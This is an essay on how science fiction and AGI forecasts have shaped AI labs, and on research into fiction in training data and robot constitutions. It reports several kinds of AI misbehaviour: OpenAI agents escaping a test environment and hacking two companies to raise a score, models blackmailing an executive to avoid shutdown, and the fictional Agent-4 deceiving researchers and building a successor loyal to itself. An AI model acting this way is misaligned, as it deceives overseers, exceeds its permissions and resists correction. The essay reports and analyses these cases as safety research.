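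Mallaby leans towards seeing this race as inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer disagrees, because countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have kept to nuclear weapons treaties. The reviewer also suspects that some people mention China mainly to justify a competition they already wanted.

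## Stories of the AGI future and what the labs do, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, some of the people who are building AGI, or used to, have published long accounts of how the race to build it might go. The main ones are by two former OpenAI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They cover much of the same ground as Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns against sounding like science fiction. None is a novel, but one has an invented company, a plot and two endings.

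### Aschenbrenner's trendlines

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said it was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (Aschenbrenner, 2024).

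Aschenbrenner reached that date by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an OOM a year, or roughly 3.2 times, and better algorithms added about as much. Together they made a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold over four years. The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to the level of a clever high-school student, so he expected another jump of that size by 2027. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks.

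His next step was much bolder. Hundreds of millions of AGIs would take over AI research and make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year or less. At half an OOM a year, ten years' progress is 5 OOMs, so algorithms would become 100,000 times more efficient. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion with numerical estimates added. Nobody had measured how much faster research goes when machines do the thinking but still have to wait for experiments to run, so this step, unlike the first, could not simply extend measured trends.

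The later essays read more like a thriller. In them, the American government takes notice and by 2027 or 2028 has some kind of AGI programme, "The Project", run from secure rooms. Aschenbrenner suggests that the few hundred people who see this coming may be remembered like the physicists who built the atomic bomb. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

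### Amodei's two essays and Altman's

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) described what might happen if everything went right with AI. He said Anthropic had avoided the subject partly because people who discuss it often sound too "sci-fi", with talk of uploaded minds, space exploration and "general cyberpunk vibes". He thought this made their claims seem unreal and carried unstated assumptions about what kind of future people should want. He disliked even the term AGI and preferred "powerful AI", which he summarized as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies.

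Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world in days. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and scientists can't answer some questions until somebody builds a bigger instrument. He therefore asked how much extra intelligence would help with each kind of problem. He thought it would help a lot in biology, because a small number of inventive people had made most of the important discoveries, often years later than they could have. He expected AI to defeat most diseases within five to ten years of its arrival. He also thought AI would help build better AI, but less than people might imagine.

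Amodei ended with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, admitting in a footnote, "I am breaking my own rule not to make this about science fiction." In the novel, a man from a society called the Culture defeats the emperor of a cruel society at the game that decides who rules it. Amodei took this as a picture of how fairness and cooperation tend to win.

Amodei relaxed the rule further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He named his chapter on AI that escapes control "I'm sorry, Dave", after HAL's refusal in *2001*. He also asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser in about 2027, when a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears. The adviser would have to worry about the country's own aims, terrorists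 or dictators who might use it, and its effect on everyone else's jobs.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) was far more cheerful. It began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman predicted agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that find new insights in 2026, and perhaps useful robots in 2027. People would get used to each wonder in turn, so the singularity would happen "bit by bit". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared this kind of writing to "a teenager's first sci-fi novel".

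### *AI 2027*

The text most like fiction came from a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the next five years, and OpenAI later hired him, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His new team says the scenario's correct predictions included sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. After leaving OpenAI, he and his team wrote a sequel, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells the story of an invented American company called OpenBrain.

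OpenBrain numbers its models instead of naming them. By mid-2027 they do most of the company's research, making it ten times faster, and they help produce Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher with aims of its own. Agent-4 lies about research that might expose it and designs its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than people. Human researchers find out, and the public is alarmed. The people in charge must decide what to do when the evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but not conclusive and China is only months behind.

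The story splits into two endings at this point. In one, the company keeps racing and the machines eventually exterminate humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of its AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The podcast makers Rodriguez and Cox summarise this second ending as "an irreversible concentration of power".

"AI 2027" draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the material in what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "an engaging style". The story follows one dated sequence of events, which makes it more gripping than an ordinary scenario plan and easier to prove wrong.

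### How the dates have fared

The team became more cautious during 2025. The Gentle Light, a news digest, reported that the team had moved its forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to about 2034. Its members disagreed, and Kokotajlo's own median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The team considers this milestone reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

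A few months later they brought the dates forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at mid-2028. The main evidence came from METR, which measures AI by how long its tasks would take a skilled person. New models were completing longer tasks than the project had expected, and it concluded that the length was doubling in less than five and a half months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had always expected a longer wait, observed that the project had drifted towards its position in 2025 and then "snapped back". It also found many of the story's specific predictions "scarily close" to what had happened.

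A mid-2026 follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. The story covers about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At a steady 70 to 90 per cent of that speed, the same events would take 37 to 47 months and end between spring 2028 and early 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the forecast is that progress will speed up once machines do the research, and a small delay before that point could grow or shrink after it.

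The date in the title will probably be off by a year or more, but many people in 2025 expected it to be off by decades. The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later, which suggests that they trust their measurements more than their plot.

### From old novels to current plans

The argument that such stories steer the labs has three steps:

1. Science fiction has supplied computing companies with goals and names.
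2. The leaders of the AGI labs cite science fiction, and now write about the future themselves.
3. These stories therefore help to set the labs' goals.

The first premise is true but weaker than it sounds. Companies have taken many names from science fiction, and a few, such as Amazon with the *Star Trek* computer, seem to have taken a goal, but they have very rarely taken a design. A shared goal from fiction can also fail, as the metaverse did at Meta.

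Altman and Elon Musk were both discussing the singularity in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) remarked that people had once associated the term mostly with science fiction. Amodei still cites stories, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

But Amodei mostly uses HAL, Treebeard and the aliens to illustrate points that he supports in other ways. When he explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* why powerful AI may be close, he relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. His warning about "sci-fi" suggests that he thinks the association with science fiction puts people off. John Walker had the same worry when he proposed Autodesk's cyberspace project.

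The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, especially for the recent texts. William Gibson and Neal Stephenson wrote their novels before companies tried to build what was in them, whereas Altman and Amodei are describing plans that they control. If OpenAI does what Altman predicts, he may simply have been announcing its strategy. Even Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI, credits his material partly to "SF-gossip", meaning talk already circulating in San Francisco, and thanks several lab researchers for conversations. Showing influence therefore requires comparing the dates of the texts with the dates of particular decisions.

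### The automated researcher

OpenAI's clearest parallel with these stories is its plan to automate its own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The previous autumn, Altman had described the 2028 date as an internal goal and warned that the company might miss it.

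The plots of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* depend on this same step, and both came out before OpenAI set the date. But when OpenAI started the Superalignment team in July 2023, it had already said it wanted to build a roughly human-level automated researcher to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Aschenbrenner joined that team, so he is more likely to have taken a version of the idea from OpenAI than to have given it to the company.

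OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to automate research. Its models were getting better at programming, customers were paying for that skill, and its researchers spent much of their time writing code. Any software company in this position would use its product in its own work. According to Amodei, AI companies have used their models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data.

Good and Vinge's older argument about an intelligence explosion may have influenced how important OpenAI considered the goal of automating AI research. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the ability to use advanced AI to speed up AI research is perhaps the most significant thing about it, and called the present arrangement "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". A company that had never heard of the intelligence explosion would probably have treated automated research as a way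 to save money, and might not have set a public deadline for it. This is an inference from what Altman wrote, since no published OpenAI planning document credits a story.

Amodei knows the same argument but thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors with no human involvement. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher doesn't require that, because people could still supervise the system. But the two companies' statements show that people can believe the story of recursive self-improvement and still disagree about whether to speed it up.

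### China and the data centres

All the darker texts include a race with China. Aschenbrenner thought the free world's survival would depend on it, and Amodei argued in January 2026 that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would "simply keep going". In *AI 2027*, the race makes slowing down risky. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario's readers include JD Vance, the American vice president, who is in a position to act on it.

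American policy was moving in this direction before any of these texts appeared. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, nearly two years before *Situational Awareness*, and military rivalry was reason enough. Kokotajlo had predicted such controls in 2021, but that is no better evidence that he influenced the policy than Hugo Gernsback's prediction of radar is evidence that he influenced its development.

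The government also hasn't very closely followed the course Aschenbrenner predicted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected officials to lock down the technology, but they made commercial deals and loosened export controls. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If his essays had strongly influenced Washington, that influence should have shown in these decisions.

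Aschenbrenner did better on data centres, predicting that companies would spend trillions of dollars by the end of the decade. But it is hard to credit him with causing the spending, because his own opening says that talk in San Francisco had moved over the previous year from $10 billion clusters of computers to $100 billion ones and then to trillion-dollar ones. In March 2024, three months before he published, The Information had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data centre project that could cost $100 billion.

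The essays may have persuaded some investors, and Aschenbrenner's fund gave them a way to act on the forecast. But companies had a simpler motive, which was that larger models had kept working better and customers were paying to use them. Altman described this as a flywheel, in which the economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure. This can continue only while people expect the revenue to arrive, and stories about AGI can help sustain that expectation for a while.

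### The calls to slow down

In 2026, several lab leaders changed their position on slowing AI within months, which makes that year the best test of whether stories or events drive the labs. Amodei wrote in January that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", but in September he called for a slowdown.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Amodei calls substantial slowing untenable, but supports chip controls to buy some time |
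| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause |
| 9 July | Kokotajlo's team calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes principles for legislation |

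OpenAI's agents broke out of a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it made OpenAI pause its training. He later said companies might have to pace AI development so that society could prepare.

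The letter followed a week after the disclosure. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading labs. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, though they did not yet ask anyone to do so. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

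Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he believed researchers could learn this from the newer models.

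Both reasons are real events, and Amodei had known the relevant stories for years without reaching this conclusion. In 2024 he had expected AI's help with AI research to matter less than people imagined. The evidence available to him has changed since then, though outsiders can't check some of it because it comes from inside his company. Anthropic's statement in June shows that the company was moving towards this position before the hacking became public.

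Stories probably affected how people interpreted the incident. Nobody was hurt and it caused little economic damage, so a manager who wasn't thinking about runaway AI might have treated it as an embarrassing security failure. Amodei sketched a short scenario in which a much stronger system behaved the same way. *AI 2027*, *2001* and many other stories had made that kind of extrapolation familiar.

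There are also commercial explanations. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A leading company loses less from a general slowdown than companies trying to catch up. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but didn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. His objection to self-regulation applies whether Amodei got his ideas from evidence, novels or his investors.

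Amodei's main new proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was a "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Amodei also disclosed that the company had delayed one pretraining run, the first stage of building a model, by six weeks. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable.

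Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded the next day with estimates of how much these measures would slow progress, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He calculated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though he thought his model slightly underestimated this delay. All the figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. If they are even roughly right, the labs' statements about speed have so far changed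 much more than their actual pace.

### Misread books and narrow choices

The historian Jill Lepore, the scholar Ali Rıza Taşkale and Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, have criticised how technology leaders use science fiction. Taken together, they argue that founders misread the books and tell stories that leave everyone else to choose between salvation and ruin. Finn isn't opposed to technological optimism, since he co-edited the anthology that came out of Stephenson's Project Hieroglyph.

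Misreadings are easy to find. In a 2021 *New York Times* essay on Musk, Lepore pointed out that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, one of his favourite books, makes fun of the extremely rich. Amodei's use of *The Player of Games* is also selective. One of the Culture's machines blackmails the hero into the journey, and he learns at the end that the Culture has used him to bring down the empire. A reader could fairly conclude that even kind machines manipulate people when they think the cause is good. The founders who admire Banks also all run companies that own their models, while no company owns the Culture's Minds.

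Misreading a novel doesn't make a plan wrong, though. Amodei's case for fairness and cooperation would be no worse if Banks had never written his novels. The more serious charge is that the stories narrow what people think is possible. Aschenbrenner wrote that "if we're lucky, we'll be in an all-out race with the CCP", China's ruling party, and if not, "an all-out war". Amodei ended *The Adolescence of Technology* with a choice between a beautiful society and "slavery and destruction". Continuations' *Machina Deus* found a "deep longing for a submission to gods" in Amodei's earlier essay, despite its numbers and footnotes.

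Amodei has partly answered this criticism. He objects to prophecies of both salvation and doom, and his list of dangers includes unemployment and extreme wealth, which fit neither. The critics also rely mostly on founders' public statements, which are better evidence of the founders' rhetoric than of how their companies spend money.

But the critics are right that none of the main texts gives the choice not to build superintelligence a story of its own, and the debate over pacing makes this especially clear. Amodei, Altman and Kokotajlo's team disagree about when superintelligence should arrive and who should supervise it, but they all expect somebody to build it. Even in the team's slow scenario, it arrives in 2040. A government could instead decide to support only specialised systems, such as those for medicine or engineering, and not pursue superintelligence.

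### Forecasts meant to fail

Kokotajlo's team has a reply to the charge that it spreads the race it describes, which is that people can forecast an outcome in order to prevent it. *AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which shows what it thinks should happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, and researchers spend a cautious decade learning how to make AI safe. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, described the current path in Axios' *First look* (2026) as a "really scary status quo".

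This defence is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to judge. If progress slows, the team can credit its warning, while critics can call the forecast wrong. The team helps by publishing and updating its model, so others can see which predictions failed before anyone could have acted on them.

A warning can also encourage what it warns against. Fear of what a rival would do with AGI had already helped to create OpenAI, and a government official could finish *AI 2027* more worried about China's position than about Agent-4, much as audiences missed the warning in *Minority Report*. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling", because people who hold it have no reason to try to prevent doom.

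*AI 2027* was particularly open to this misuse because neither ending gave readers anything to copy. *Plan A* does give them something to copy, and some of the team's ideas are close to those the labs now discuss. The team had written about waiting periods, which it called "deployment lags", before Amodei proposed one. That doesn't prove he got the idea from the team, and he rejects its main recommendation to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Lifland welcomed the waiting period and asked for a longer one.

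## Fiction as training data and rules for AI models

*AI 2027* could also affect AI without persuading anyone at a lab. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including novels, film summaries and forecasts about AI, so a story can change a product even if no engineer has read it. *Snow Crash*, by contrast, could influence Google Earth only through people such as John Hanke.

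This kind of influence is also easier to test than fiction's influence on a company, such as *Star Trek*'s on Amazon, because researchers can train two copies of a model, one with text about AI and one without, and compare how they behave.

### How a story could reach a model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which requires it to learn how different kinds of characters usually behave, including fictional computers, which often deceive or attack people. The developer then trains the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant. In situations this training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

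Models can pick up a behaviour from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model fine-tuned on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The article also reports that Claude 4, during training, sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic had published. Those transcripts came from real experiments, so research on misbehaving AI may influence models' behaviour as much as fiction does.

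The best-known possible case of fiction in training data affecting models' behaviour comes from a 2025 Anthropic study that put each of sixteen models in charge of email at an invented company. Each model found that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta blackmailed him 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web (2026), and Claude models also blackmailed him.

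Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools such as email. They think that in the unfamiliar setting, Claude treated the prompt as the start of "a dramatic story" and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits this explanation.

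They add that Claude "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction, but this is a guess, since they didn't train a model without science fiction for comparison. The scenario, with its secret affair and threatened computer, is also much more like a thriller than most office email is, so results from it may overstate how often models behave this way at work.

### Models trained with more or less text about AI

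Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each version learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed material about AI, including villains such as HAL. This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents about AIs facing serious decisions. The AIs chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

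They then asked each model 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad choice. In a question based on *AI 2027*, for example, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

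| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, matched questions (%) | Bad choices, textbook questions (%) | Matched questions after later training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good behaviour added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The last column shows the models after training on example conversations and preferred answers, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples made 36 percentage points fewer bad choices than the ordinary model before that training and 25 points fewer after it, so about two-thirds of the difference remained.

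The ordinary model made bad choices 45 per cent of the time, which doesn't show much of a preference for bad behaviour, since guessing would give 50 per cent. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. After later training, the model with added bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model made bad choices 42 or 43 per cent of the time after later training, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

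The experiment has other limits. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two answers is much simpler than running a company's email. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because the invented documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film summaries.

### Whether later training matters more

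Some readers told AI Futures Project that publishing its story *AI 2027* might help to bring about a hostile AI. The project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replied that anything the project writes is "a drop in the ocean" of training text, and that later training has much more influence. For example, Claude doesn't usually behave like the Terminator, but it does seem to share Anthropic's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people writing on the internet care less about.

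The first point is convincing for a single story but not for a whole genre. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) reports that fiction is very heavily represented in the training data of Meta's LLaMA models, though most fiction isn't about AI. The text that Tice and colleagues added made up only 1 per cent of the data, but it came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 novels' worth. One more novel would make almost no difference at that scale.

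The second point has good support. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and similar problems. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both copies trained on them did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

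Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that a small amount of later training can override such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two differed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of the examples were replaced with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often.

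Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about good AI behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers. The results may differ because this later training also aimed at good behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left safety training out of its test. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. Such documents seem to help most when the later training leaves a question open and does not encourage the opposite behaviour.

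Stories can have a much stronger effect if a model is trained on them last. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a finished commercial model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, an adviser began to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users.

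None of these stories contained an AI. The model copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, apparently because the helpful ones were more like an assistant. If pretraining works the same way, removing every evil robot from the data would still leave many bad examples. A kind doctor who lies to patients might then influence a chatbot more than the Terminator does.

### Anthropic's constitution and stories

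Anthropic has responded by writing a different character for its model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. The company wants Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity, which need not resemble the AIs in stories. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training material for future versions.

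Some of this material is fiction. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that follow the constitution. Many are about ordinary difficult conversations, and none involve blackmail. A narrator explains what the AI is thinking as it sets limits, handles criticism or stays calm, so that a model trained on the stories can learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

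Training an experimental model on stories like these and documents about the constitution reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

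Ordinary chat examples worked even better for their size. A set of 3 million tokens, in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas, reduced bad behaviour across three tests from 22 to about 1 per cent. The starting models and tests differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that stories can supplement later training but not replace it. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) also found that chat examples were effective at giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash lasting traits.

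Anthropic says it has applied the techniques in its report to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. Its stories are written for models rather than managers, but unlike those made for Intel and Sony, they have a measured effect in experiments.

### Novels for training sets

People outside the labs are also writing fiction for models to train on. Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 for a project he described in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. He used AI to produce 5,000 novels, many based on classics. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who "doesn't turn evil in the third act", as Silverbook put it in *Silicon Morality Plays*.

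He then produced 40,000 shorter stories about benevolent, angel-like beings in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The stories avoid the word "AI". The idea was to train a model on them and then tell it that it was one of these beings, so that it wouldn't draw on what it had learned about robots.

Tice and colleagues tested both stories and invented documents, and the stories did much worse in their main experiment. When told that it was one of the special beings, the model made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model, but the team had also removed text about AI from its training data, which could account for some of the improvement.

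The main documents had an advantage because they described situations very similar to the test questions. Most of a novel's text is also about plot, scenery and other characters. In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook said he had become more pessimistic about using fiction, since blunt and repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better. He proposed trying something closer to television for toddlers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that needs no plot. It adds first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents.

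Another project, *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, offers $5,000 in prizes for AI-written stories and essays in which AIs protect animals and other non-human minds. Its organisers plan to offer the collection to labs. If this kind of training works, any campaign group will have a reason to do the same, and the labs will have to decide whose stories to accept.

### Why Asimov's laws fail

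Fiction can also supply rules for a model to follow. Isaac Asimov set out the most famous ones in his story "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not harm a human, or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first rule. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

Two of the laws conflict in the same story. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. They give the order casually, and Speedy's makers have strengthened his third law because he was expensive. The selenium pool is dangerous, so his urge to protect himself grows as he approaches. At a certain distance it balances the order, and he runs in circles. One of the men finally puts his own life in danger, which triggers the first law and breaks the deadlock.

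In "Liar!" (1941), a robot that can read minds tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o also made the model flatter users, though for a different reason. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world's economy decide that they must protect humanity as a whole, and quietly take control. Asimov's laws of robotics are less precise than they sound, because they depend on words such as "harm" that a robot has to interpret. Asimov also needed the laws to fail to create conflict in his stories.

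Anthropic seems to have learned a similar lesson, whether or not from Asimov. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". This approach avoids some of Speedy's problems, but it also leaves more for the model to interpret, and the machines in "The Evitable Conflict" went wrong in interpreting their rules.

### Google DeepMind's robot constitution

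Google DeepMind adapted Asimov's laws of robotics, whereas patents that name him often do so only in passing. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system in which AI models look at a robot's surroundings and suggest tasks for it. The models' instructions include a "robot constitution" that begins with three laws based on Asimov's.

DeepMind removed the duty not to allow harm through inaction, because its robots could do little to help and it didn't want to bias them towards inaction. It also moved self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the other way round.

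Under these laws, Speedy would have stayed away from the pool instead of running in circles, and he would have had no duty to rescue the man who put himself in danger. The lack of that duty would have been fatal on Mercury, but it is reasonable for a one-armed robot in an office. Asimov had considered removing the inaction clause in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where an expert warns that a robot without it could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight, and then decide not to.

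DeepMind's more specific rules deal with that danger. The robot may not attempt tasks involving people, animals or other living things, handle sharp or electrical objects, or lift anything heavier than a book. These rules probably provided most of the protection in practice, and any careful engineer could have written them without reading Asimov. DeepMind also used safeguards outside the constitution, including a human supervisor with an off switch.

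### Science fiction as a test

DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, named after Isaac Asimov, which tests whether a model can recognise dangerous or undesirable actions. The test situations come from images of real places and hospital injury reports, not from Asimov's stories. The researchers also had models write constitutions and revise them to handle difficult cases. A model given the best of these constitutions agreed with people's judgments 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or with no constitution.

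The later ASIMOV tests keep Asimov's name but draw very little on his work. ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models understand injuries, respect the limits of a particular robot body and notice danger in video. According to *ARC* (2026), models did better with text than with video, and none reasoned well enough about a specific robot's limits. DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

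*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws on 824 novels, films, series and science books, including works by Asimov, Iain M. Banks and Ursula K. Le Guin. It used a language model to recall moments when a robot or AI made an important decision, and to turn them into 9,056 questions with alternative answers. People then voted on the answers to a smaller set of questions.

The fictional machines' decisions matched people's judgments only 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent for a model with no constitution and 95.8 per cent for one with a constitution generated from the stories. A model can therefore learn these stories well without copying their villains, at least when asked directly what to do. That is an easier test than the blackmail scenario, where the model was not told that it faced an ethical question. When the researchers added a prompt designed to provoke bad choices, the model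 without a constitution matched people's judgments only 23.3 per cent of the time, hardly more than the fictional machines, while a model with a constitution matched them 92.3 per cent of the time.
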